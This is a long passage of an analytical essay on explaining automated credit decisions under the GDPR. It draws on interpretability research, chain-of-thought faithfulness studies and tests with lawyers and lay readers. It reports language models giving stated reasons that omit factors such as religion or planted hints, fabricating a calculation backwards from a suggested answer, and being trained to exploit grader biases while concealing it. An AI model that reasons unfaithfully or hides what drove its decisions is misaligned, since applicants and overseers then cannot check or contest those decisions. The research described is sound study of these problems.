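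Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for a prompt they offer as representative. The first, which measures how far features rather than error terms explain the important steps, was 0.80 out of 1. The second, a stricter score that rewards complete explanations, was 0.61. Making a graph easier to read lowers the first score. In another example, it was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55.

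They also changed features in both the replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph that is roughly right about neighbouring steps can therefore be wrong about a long chain of them, and an explanation of a loan decision needs the whole chain.

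An explanation that doesn't account for attention can miss the most important step. When a model picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose option B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how B came to be marked that way. Explanations of a lender's model that reads bank statements may have the same problem, because the model's output depends heavily on which of several hundred lines it picks out.

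A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The work was exploratory, but its success rate would be far too low for a legal duty, because a lender owes an explanation to every applicant who asks.

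*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) improves on parts of this. Instead of training a substitute, Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights themselves into simple pieces that add up to the original. They look for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces for any one input. To test this, an adversarial procedure searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces, and the output should hold up even then. This is a much tougher check than removing pieces at random. They used the pieces to trace how a model chooses "his" or "her" and closes brackets, and to edit its predictions about emotions by hand. But the model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they caution that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation.

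Anthropic has also tried to make internal explanations readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals, where 0 per cent is no better than always guessing the average. This figure doesn't measure how many statements in the descriptions are true, and some are false. For example, when the model is given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. A similar error in a letter to an applicant could list a debt that the applicant doesn't have.

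It also matters whether a circuit describes the system or just one decision. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using 1,000 examples of each task. With circuits built from large components, a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. With circuits built from single neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent. But the large-component circuits were not specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but changed from one example to the next.

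Those figures come from one of two methods for finding circuits, and the methods disagreed. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 would mean identical), while the circuits the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If lending is like these tasks, a lender that reported its model's "credit circuit" might be describing parts the model uses to read any input. A circuit of single neurons might fit one applicant but explain little about how the model handles the next.

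### "Unit on, minus 10"

The loan network has none of these coverage problems, so it shows which problems remain when the internal explanation is correct. Suppose the lender tells the applicant "unit on, minus 10", or puts that into plain words.

| Criterion | "Unit on, minus 10" | "A missed payment together with frequent moves cost you 10 further points" |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fails, as it names no personal data | Names both kinds of data, but not the entries |
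| Procedure | Gives one deduction without its condition | Gives one deduction and roughly when it applies |
| Actual application | Passes for this step | Passes for this step if the translation is right |
| Result | Fails, because a score of 50 would also mean refusal | Fails on its own for the same reason |
| Intelligibility | Fails | Probably passes |
| Contestability | Fails | Gives the applicant two facts to check |

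The plain sentence could pass the test as part of a letter that also lists the entries, the other two deductions, the score and the cut-off, though "two or more address changes" would be better than "frequent moves". The version that refers to the unit could not pass in any letter, even though it is faithful to the network.

Switching the unit off turns the network into the additive card, which makes the same decisions as the full network at a cut-off of 60. Researchers who looked only at approvals and refusals would conclude that the unit does nothing.

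The explanation now depends on how the unit is translated into words. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the rule looks at 20 applicants for whom the unit is on. All of them have moved at least twice, so the analyst labels the unit "frequent moves". The label fits every example but leaves out the missed payment. An applicant who relied on the label would calculate that, with a clean payment record, they would have scored 70 − 10 − 10 = 50 and still been refused. They would actually have scored 60 and got the loan.

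The mistake is easy to find here, because running all twelve cells with the unit on and off shows a difference only in the four where m ≥ 1 and a ≥ 2. No one can do this for a feature that responds to free text, because there is no complete list of possible texts. Ameisen and colleagues came close when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100, since they could try all 10,000 sums. They found that they had made many labelling mistakes when working from ordinary examples alone. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum that ends in 5. They ask how much worse such errors must be for subtler concepts.

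A lender could easily make the same kind of error by naming a unit after the result that tends to follow from it. "High-risk applicant" would be a natural label for h, since every applicant with h on scores 40 or less, but applicants couldn't learn from that label why they scored low.

### What a correct label still leaves out

Many learned features don't correspond to anything in a person's file. If a model refuses a loan because a feature for money trouble was active, the lender still has to say which payments on the bank statement activated it, because the applicant can dispute those payments but can hardly dispute the feature. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly expects a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending to identify the specific behaviour.

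One concept can also be split across many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. If "money trouble" is split in the same way, two applicants refused for the same reason might receive explanations with different features in them, and the lender would have to group the features by hand before either explanation made sense.

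Attribution graphs also contain too much detail. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which is very close to the detailed description of every step that the Court of Justice ruled out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The researchers' own diagrams are much simpler because they leave out whatever the researchers consider uninteresting, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. A lender that simplified a graph this way would be choosing what to leave out of an explanation of its own conduct, and it would have an interest in the outcome.

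Explanations from inside the model also leave out the steps outside it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an account as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the neural network, and not the sampling method or other properties of the surrounding system. That is a sensible boundary for a science, but a decision can also depend on the rest of the system. In the earlier case of the lender whose software filled in two address changes by default, a perfect graph would trace the refusal back to those address changes but not to the software default that produced them.

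When a lender uses a language model, the decision can depend on random sampling as well as on the model. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 60 per cent and "approve" 40 per cent, and the lender's software draws one of the two at random. Two identical applicants could receive different decisions, and no study of the model's internals would explain the difference. An honest letter to either applicant would have to mention the draw. Article 86 of the AI Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes it, expressly extends the explanation beyond the model to the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure".

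Finally, an internal explanation does not show why a factor should count. The unit takes off 10 points because training set its weight to −10. Past borrowers with both a missed payment and several moves may really have repaid less often, or a few unusual records may have produced the weight by accident. The network looks the same either way, and only the training records could help distinguish the two cases. The six criteria do not require a justification, so an explanation should not fail for lacking one. But an applicant who thinks the deduction is unfair will not find an answer inside the model, however good the tools become.

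### When the model writes its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model might prefer to skip all this work and send the applicant the reasons the model wrote. Many current models generate a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem before the answer. Reasoning models often put it in a separate "thinking" text that users may not see, followed by a shorter visible answer. Either text may omit what changed the decision, so it may not describe the logic actually applied. It can still look like a much better legal explanation than any graph, because it usually refers to facts in the file.

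Researchers usually test this by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model picks that answer, they check whether its text mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out, mentioning some kinds as little as 25 per cent of the time.

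Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at the thinking text and the visible answer separately. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, and collected 10,506 cases in which the model chose the hinted answer. Keywords related to the hint appeared in these places:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.4% |
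| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Anyone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two times in three, though the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always mentioned the hint in its thinking text but did not mention it in any of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the thinking text but not in the answer in 19.6 per cent of cases.

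These percentages are less reliable than they look. A keyword such as "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a paraphrase of the hint may contain no keyword. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint, which may include mistakes the model would have made anyway. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, found that models were less faithful about hints based on social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. But in Young's keyword count, the professor's opinion was the hint models acknowledged most openly. Another companion study found that the choice of classifier alone could change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

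*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the inference itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a text may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. That seems right about reasoning, since any short account leaves out some influences. The argument helps a lender much less, because an applicant needs to know about any factor that changed the decision from approval to refusal, and a text that omits such a factor doesn't contain the reasons that led to the result.

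### Unmentioned factors in loans and hiring

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on decisions, including lending, rather than on quiz questions with planted hints. Seven models from 2025 acted as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications, and also as recruiters and admissions officers. Another language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed only in one of them. The researchers looked for factors that significantly shifted decisions but that the deciding model cited in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

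In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where it changed the decision. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with better English by 4.8 points and applications in a formal tone by 4.4. One pair of applications had the same finances and differed in a single sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

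To validate the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method caught 85 per cent of the secret preferences and flagged none of the open ones. It can still go wrong when a rewritten application changes more than the intended factor, and the unmentioned factors it finds are not necessarily improper. Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce the number of unmentioned factors, since QwQ-32B had as many in the loan task as a comparable model without that training.

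In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same thing in hiring. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes, and added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the instructions warned against discrimination. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

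Suppose a lender sends such text as its explanation. For many applicants it may be true, if incomplete. A difference of 3.7 percentage points on 2,500 applications is a net difference of about 93 approvals, so religion probably made no difference to most people. But it did for some, and their letters would look like everyone else's. The applicant in the example above would read that the debt ratio was too high, and might spend a year paying off debts or challenge a figure that was correct. The real ground for a challenge would be the use of religion, because the GDPR forbids lenders to base automated decisions on it except in narrow circumstances.

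An assessor should therefore treat the letter as a set of claims the lender has yet to check. The lender can rerun the application with a different debt ratio to see whether the stated reason mattered, and change other details to look for reasons the letter omits. A lender that has done neither has no evidence that its letter describes the procedure it applied. The same applies to an employer, and using a language model to write the letter excuses neither of them.

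Sending the hidden thinking text as well would reveal more, but it typically runs to thousands of tokens, so it would not be concise, and in Young's data it would still have left 11.8 per cent of cases without any mention of the hint. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for AI agents will depend less on such transcripts than on reconstructing the inputs, the tools the agent used, the approvals and the outcome. A lender could also use the language model only to extract facts from documents, and use a published scorecard to turn those facts into a decision. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, and the lender would need to check the extracted facts.

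### Internal evidence in the hands of an authority

Internal methods are still useful to the law, because an authority or a court's expert who checks a plain-language letter can use evidence that no applicant could understand.

The best example is the second half of Karvonen and Marks's study. They took texts that signalled different races or sexes, averaged the model's activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction, u. While the model assessed candidates, they replaced each activation v with

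v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If u = (1, 0), v = (5, 2) and b = 3, the new activation is (3, 2), so the part that distinguishes the groups moves to the midpoint and the rest stays the same. With this change, the differences in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The loss of general ability was small for most of the models, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

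This can support a claim that would be hard to prove from outside the model. Karvonen and Marks replaced the candidates' names with a college affiliation, either a historically Black college or a mainly white one of similar standing, and the models treated the candidates differently. An employer could reply that the colleges differ in other ways, such as reputation. But neutralising the direction for race, which the researchers had calculated from a separate set of invented texts, removed most of the difference. That is good evidence that the models were using the college as a sign of race, but it isn't proof, because the direction might also carry something else that goes along with race.

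Internal evidence can also expose a false account of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and told it that somebody had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation with an intermediate result of 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get 0.8, because the next step was to multiply by 5. Suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely, which supports this reading. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for such mismatches between a model's internal computation and its stated reasoning.

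In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader and to conceal that it was doing so. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 test conversations. One of the unwanted behaviours was adding a verse about the poem itself to a requested poem. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of that behaviour from about 48 to 12 per cent. An authority that suspected that a lender's model had a concealed preference could run a similar test.

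In both experiments, however, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. An authority often will not, and the readable descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce may help it, even though they contain some invented details. The descriptions can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, and automated auditors that used them were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. If a description of a loan application mentioned the applicant's probable religion, the authority could follow that lead by rewriting the application and checking whether the decision changed. A court can understand that kind of evidence without knowing anything about activations.

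Finding nothing suspicious inside a model is much weaker evidence than finding something. If an attribution graph shows no feature for religion, the model may have ignored religion, or religion may have influenced the output through an error term or an attention pattern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes credibly showing that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism as a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public. A lender should not be able to dismiss a statistical difference between groups by presenting a graph in which nothing looks wrong.

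The authority also needs the model's weights. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A lender that runs such a model can give a court's expert everything needed to repeat an analysis. If the lender rents a closed model from another company, it usually can't do this, and the expert has to go back to altering the inputs and comparing the decisions.

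## Testing whether the person can understand and contest the decision

An authority that has the lender's model and records can check whether a letter is accurate without showing it to anyone. To check whether applicants can understand and contest the decision, it has to ask readers, because every sentence in a letter may be true and the applicant may still not know why the lender refused the loan or what to do about it.

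### Whose understanding counts

Article 12(1) requires an explanation to be easily accessible as well as in plain language, so a good one that the lender buries in a customer portal could still fail. The article does not specify the intended reader. State and colleagues used the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but one of their experts doubted that an average user exists. It seems safer to test a letter on people like those who will receive it. Refused applicants may include people who have little schooling or are reading in a second language, and volunteers for online studies may not resemble them.

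Freiesleben and colleagues quote two legal scholars who call Article 22(3)'s right to contest a decision "barely articulated". The article does not say what a person needs in order to use that right. Huang and Grote offer a definition that an assessor could use. They consider a decision contestable if the person has information that gives them a basis for demanding its revocation, which may mean a review, a correction or a rerun. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error.

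### Nine lawyers and a refused customer

*The explanation dialogues*, by State and colleagues, comes closest to a test of both criteria by people who know the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty legal experts and obtained nine questionnaires and six half-hour interviews. As far as the researchers could tell, most of the experts were academics. Each participant played a bank's internal legal consultant reviewing explanations meant for an ordinary customer.

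The researchers built a credit model for an invented bank, using 1,000 German loan records from the 1970s. They modernised the records by changing marks to euros and ownership of a telephone to ownership of an electric car. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They trained it on 80 per cent of the records and tested it on the rest, of which it classified about 81.5 per cent correctly. The bank refused credit if the estimated risk was above 0.5. One refused customer had a risk of 0.68.

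Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole system and two of three types of decision-level explanation. They saw each of those two types twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

| Explanation | What it looked like | Experts who judged it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole system | A chart of each input's average contribution | 9 | Unclear, and no use for contesting because it left out the customer's own case |
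| SHAP, one decision | Two charts of the contributions to this customer's result | 8 | Divided on clarity and on whether it would help the customer contest |
| DiCE | A table with two altered versions of the customer's data that the model would have accepted | 6 | Mostly unclear for an average consumer, but a small majority thought it would help the customer contest |
| LORE | One rule for the refusal and one for an acceptance | 4 | Divided on clarity, and doubtful or negative about contesting |

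The explanations make these reactions easy to understand. The LORE rule contained conditions such as a checking account value of at most 0.16, which no customer could convert into a bank balance. One of the two DiCE alternatives changed the customer from having no account to having an overdrawn one, and from having at most two dependants to having at least three. This may have described the model accurately, but it would be very odd advice. One expert wrote that counterfactuals nobody could act on did not match their intuition of what an explanation is.

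The experts wanted information that the explanations lacked: how much weight each fact about the customer carried, which data the model was trained on, what the final percentage was and how DiCE had chosen its alternatives. They also asked for a plain-language written account to go with the charts. In the interviews, some suggested combining information about the system with information about the individual decision, or letting readers open further layers of detail.

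The experts also distinguished between contesting a decision and checking whether it was lawful. One praised DiCE because the customer could verify that the bank had entered the data correctly. Another could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The group thought DiCE and the decision-level SHAP charts were inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness, though some believed that both would help a customer contest a decision.

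Whether the model had classified the customer correctly made little difference to the experts' answers. That fits the law, since the right to an explanation does not depend on the refusal being wrong. But it also means we cannot tell from their ratings whether an explanation would help a wrongly refused customer notice the mistake.

The study provides stronger evidence of problems with an explanation than of its success. It was small, the researchers acknowledge that they used leading questions, and they told the experts to assume that the bank was truthful. Most importantly, the experts had to guess what an average person would understand. A chart that baffles a lawyer who has read about the subject will probably baffle an ordinary customer too, but a lawyer's approval is weak evidence that the customer would understand it.

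### Lay readers in the lender's chair

Developers seldom test explanation methods on people. In two surveys cited by State and colleagues, about a fifth of the methods had been tested this way. In loan experiments with lay people, the participants often play the lender.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for example, participants accept or reject eight practice loan requests and then eight more. One group works alone, and another sees an AI system's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. Four more groups also see an explanation: three similar applicants, Shapley values, a rule from Anchors or three counterfactuals from DiCE. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gives participants eleven facts about each applicant. They decide first alone and then with the AI system's help, each time naming the three facts that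 influenced them most.

This design measures whether an explanation helps someone judge a stranger's application. A refused applicant, who knows their own life but has not seen anyone else's file, wants to find out whether something went wrong with their own application. Seeing three similar applicants might help a loan officer a good deal, but it would not help the refused applicant find a wrong entry in their file. So even a large effect in such an experiment would be little evidence that an explanation satisfies Article 12 or Article 22(3). The two-stage procedure is still worth copying because it shows what the explanation adds to what people would have thought without it.

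Asking readers questions with right answers is a safer measure than asking whether they found the letter clear or trust the lender more. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) cites research on procedural justice which found that people can value transparency and a chance to take part even if neither affects the outcome. A letter could therefore raise trust without helping anybody judge the decision.

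### Questions with right answers

*Going beyond computer says no examining the right to information* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice left open what counts as meaningful information. It proposes guidelines based on computer science and the work of American standards agencies. A lender could use such guidelines to decide what to put in a letter, but only testing the letter with readers can show whether they can understand and contest the decision.

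The following test is a proposal, and nothing in the GDPR prescribes it. Suppose the lender in the loan model is choosing between three letters, all of which mention the cut-off of 60:

- **Letter A** gives the SHAP attribution. The applicant started from 70 points and lost 15 for the missed payment and 15 for the address changes.
- **Letter B** gives the whole rule in words, including the extra 10 points for having both a missed payment and two or more address changes. It also gives the score of 40.
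- **Letter C** leaves out the extra deduction. It states that everyone starts from 70 points and loses 10 for each missed payment and 5 for each address change.

The assessor asks readers what the score was and what would have changed the result. The table shows the answers a careful reader would work out from each letter.

| Question | Right answer | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
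| Approved with no missed payments? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approved with one address change instead of two? | No | No | No | No |
| Approved with no address changes? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What was the score? | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Careful readers of Letter A get two of the four questions wrong, although its numbers are correct. Letter C is false, but its readers get everything right except the score. If the assessor had asked only about approvals and refusals, readers of the false letter would have done as well as readers of the complete one. Testing a letter on readers therefore cannot replace replaying the decision.

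Letter B lists no counterfactuals, so its readers have to apply the rule. If a letter does list them, readers could copy the answer to a listed case, so the assessor should ask about one that the letter leaves out, such as somebody with no missed payments and three address changes (55 points, a refusal).

The assessor should also ask which facts the lender used, and offer income, age and postcode as possible answers alongside the two real inputs. Many readers will assume that a lender looks at income. If they still tick it after reading the letter, the lender should add to the letter that it used only those two inputs.

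Guessing can make a letter look better than it is, because someone who guesses gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. A comparison group that receives only the refusal corrects for this. If 85 of 100 people with the letter answer a question correctly, compared with 55 of 100 without it, the letter raises the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points. Reporting each question separately is also better, because an average can hide a point on which the letter failed completely. If every reader misses the same one of four questions and gets the others right, the average is still 75 per cent.

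To test whether readers can contest the decision, the assessor should ask an open question, such as "What would you challenge, and what would you send as proof?" The assessor could give readers a decision letter based on two address changes and ask them to imagine that they have moved only once. An answer might score zero for a general complaint, one point for identifying the incorrect entry, and two for also naming evidence that would settle the matter, such as a tenancy record. Two people should score the answers independently, since they may disagree.

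A second group should receive a letter based on correct data. Suppose 34 of 40 readers challenge the address entry when it is wrong, but 30 of 40 challenge it when it is right. The letter has then made people suspicious without helping them much to find the error. If only 4 of 40 challenge the correct entry, the letter is helping readers tell a wrong entry from a right one.

### A wrong entry and an unfair rule

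A loan applicant might contest the model's refusal for quite different reasons, and the best explanation for one reason can be useless for another.

Suppose first that both address changes belong to a namesake. The applicant needs to see the entries, with the addresses, the dates and the credit bureau that supplied them. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The record might be out of date. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention the ratio and state a threshold that she knew she already met. Since such errors tend to be random, the bank cannot know which counterfactual to send. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

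A letter to the loan applicant could therefore simply say, "We counted two address changes, in March and October, based on data from this credit bureau." The applicant can reply with a tenancy record and ask the lender to rerun the application, which would now succeed. The applicant can do this without understanding how the model combines its inputs.

Now suppose that the record is right, but the applicant, who has moved twice, thinks that moving house should not count. A list of dates and addresses only repeats what they already know. To make their argument, they need to know that the lender would have approved the loan if they had never moved, and that moving counts for more when someone has also missed a payment. They can then argue that the lender is treating a change of home as a sign of unreliability, when they moved because the rent went up. Knowing the lender's reason would also help.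 SCHUFA told the court in Bayreuth that creditors often cannot reach people who move frequently, and an applicant who had given every creditor the new address would have a good answer to that.

EU credit law offers some support for this second challenge. Article 18(3) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* quotes, requires lenders to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant could dispute whether a change of address meets that description, but only after learning that it affected the decision.

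A rule that is sensible for most people may also fit this person badly, even when the record is right. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can lead to anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply to him. Similarly, the loan applicant may have moved twice because an employer transferred them and paid for both moves.

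The lender's model has no input for an employer's transfer, so rerunning it would not help. The applicant needs a human reviewer who can depart from the score. Freiesleben and colleagues connect this kind of evidence with the right in Article 22(3) to express one's point of view, and note that it reverses the usual roles, because the applicant has to explain to the lender why the new fact makes repayment more likely.

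Many people would not realise that the transfer was worth mentioning. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all their own habits but not which one matters to a doctor. They suggest giving people case workers who know the law, the field and the model. When an assessor tests a letter, readers should answer the questions about the data and the result unaided, because Article 12 requires a form they can understand. For the question about what to challenge, it seems reasonable to test a second group with help from a debt adviser. If only the readers with an adviser find the error, the letter contains enough information but does not make clear how to use it.

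### Whether an explanation should justify the decision

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that explanations of a model's computation give consumers the wrong kind of information. In the paper's credit-scoring examples, a bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40 per cent to a refusal, or that it would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant learns that age mattered, but not why a bank should be allowed to refuse credit because of it.

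Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. We expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to report which neurons fired or what mood they were in. A judge who relied on an expert cannot just write that the expert decided the matter. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. Górski thinks the right to explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction" without such a justification.

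Official guidance from the Article 29 Working Party also recommends, as good practice, telling people why a controller considers certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. In two of the interviews by State and colleagues, the experts argued prominently for adding a justification.

Article 15 requires controllers to explain the logic involved, not to justify it, and other provisions govern lawfulness. Article 5 requires controllers to process data lawfully and fairly and to limit it to what is necessary, Article 6 requires a legal basis, and credit and discrimination law add their own limits. One of the experts interviewed said that "explanation is not meant for lawfulness".

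This reply is right that the legal duty to explain a decision does not require justifying it. If it did, no unlawful decision could have an adequate explanation, and a lender that honestly disclosed an indefensible rule would breach the duty.

The comparison with judges also has a weakness. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons are bad, so the reasons have to support the result. A lender's score leads to a refusal whatever reasons the letter contains. If lenders only had to give a persuasive argument, they could write one unrelated to the calculation. Górski suggests that language models could turn the output of explanation methods into justifications, but recognises that the models invent facts and proposes constraining them with logical rules. Such models also tend to leave out factors that changed a decision, which is another reason for caution.

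Still, an applicant who objects to the use of address changes does need to know what the lender thinks they indicate. One sentence would often be enough, and a lender that refuses to write it makes the decision harder to contest. An assessor should encourage lenders to include that sentence but should not fail a letter that lacks it. Any reason the lender does give must be the real one. For the extra 10-point deduction, the lender would have to say that the training procedure found the pattern in past records and that nobody chose it.

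Huang and Grote suggest a sensible division between justifying a model and contesting a decision. They treat justification as the question of whether the model should be used at all, for the whole population it affects, and expect developers and decision-makers to show that it is reliable. When someone contests a single decision, that person has to find the error. On this view, the lender should defend its use of address changes publicly or to an authority, rather than justify it anew in every letter.

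Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, want the explanation itself to take the form of an argument. In one method they describe, a past case becomes three rules, with one rule in favour of each side and a third that settles which prevails. For applicants with no more than two address changes, the loan model's decisions would look like this:

1. Having at most one missed payment favours approval.
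2. Having moved house favours refusal.
3. The second rule prevails if the applicant has missed a payment.

These rules give the right decision for everyone in that group, and the applicant can see at once that the third rule is the one to attack. However, the lender adds up points and does not weigh arguments, so it would have to check the translation as it would any other surrogate. Prajescu and Confalonieri also list testing in real judicial settings as remaining work.

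### A pyrrhic victory or a useful simplification

The strongest criticism of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as a tool for contesting decisions comes from Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (March 2025), Metikoš called the ruling a pyrrhic victory because its requirements both strengthen and weaken people's ability to assess AI systems for themselves. Metikoš was harsher that August in *A Procedural Sedative*, warning that explanations could placate people with information that does not really help them contest anything.

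Metikoš argues that because the Court excludes information too technical for a lay person, controllers can generate and select the explanations themselves, even though they have an interest in avoiding blame. Explanations of opaque models can also contradict one another. If a controller invokes trade secrets, the case goes to overburdened authorities, which gives the controller an easy way to delay. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation".

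That conclusion goes too far, because the Court required an explanation of what the controller actually applied. Metikoš has a stronger case about verification, because the Court gave applicants no means of checking what they are told. The point about technical information is also partly right. The Court did not oblige controllers to send a formula, so they may refuse one even to an applicant who has a statistician friend to help interpret it.

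Others regard the simplicity as an advantage. The law firm CMS subtitled its commentary, *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". Górski, who is critical of technical explanations, agrees that source code, weights and training data would give consumers nothing they could act on. One of the experts who judged the SHAP charts thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, as long as it showed them where to inquire further.

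The disagreement is partly about which error the applicant needs to find. If the credit bureau has mixed up two people, a short letter with dates and addresses is much more useful than a formula. But a simple letter protects the lender when the letter itself is wrong, as Letter C is, because it hides the error. Letter C gives neither the full rule nor the real score, so nobody could discover the missing deduction from it alone. A debt adviser who had the rule would find the deduction quickly.

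A lender can serve both kinds of reader by sending a plain letter and offering the technical details separately. One of the experts proposed a similar layered explanation to State and colleagues. Metikoš would go further and use Article 86 of the AI Act to require readable models and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. The Court has yet to interpret that article.

An assessor can test whether a letter calms applicants without helping them. Readers who receive the letter with the planted address error can also rate how fairly they think the lender treated them. The letter is merely calming if it raises that rating compared with a bare refusal but doesn't lead more people to find the error.

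## Combining the checks into a verdict

After checking a lender's letter against the six criteria, an assessor may find that its data and counterfactuals are correct but its account of the procedure is incomplete. The GDPR has no rule for combining such results into one verdict, and the Court of Justice did not supply one. Researchers have proposed rules, but mostly for explanation methods in general rather than single letters.

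### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues built a scoring scheme for the EU's AI Act. A legal expert among them coded the Act's explanation duties by who must receive the explanation, what it must cover and whether it comes before or after the decision. They then translated each duty into properties that a method can have. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation of a single decision, given afterwards. The explanation should name only inputs that mattered (no false positives), miss none that mattered (no false negatives), change little when the input changes little (stability), and be short (sparsity). They marked resistance to deliberate manipulation as partly required, and completeness and fine detail as not required.

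To choose the methods, they went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 of them and concentrated on those that at least ten surveys cited. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after checking the literature. They then combined the ratings within each of three categories, faithfulness, robustness and complexity:

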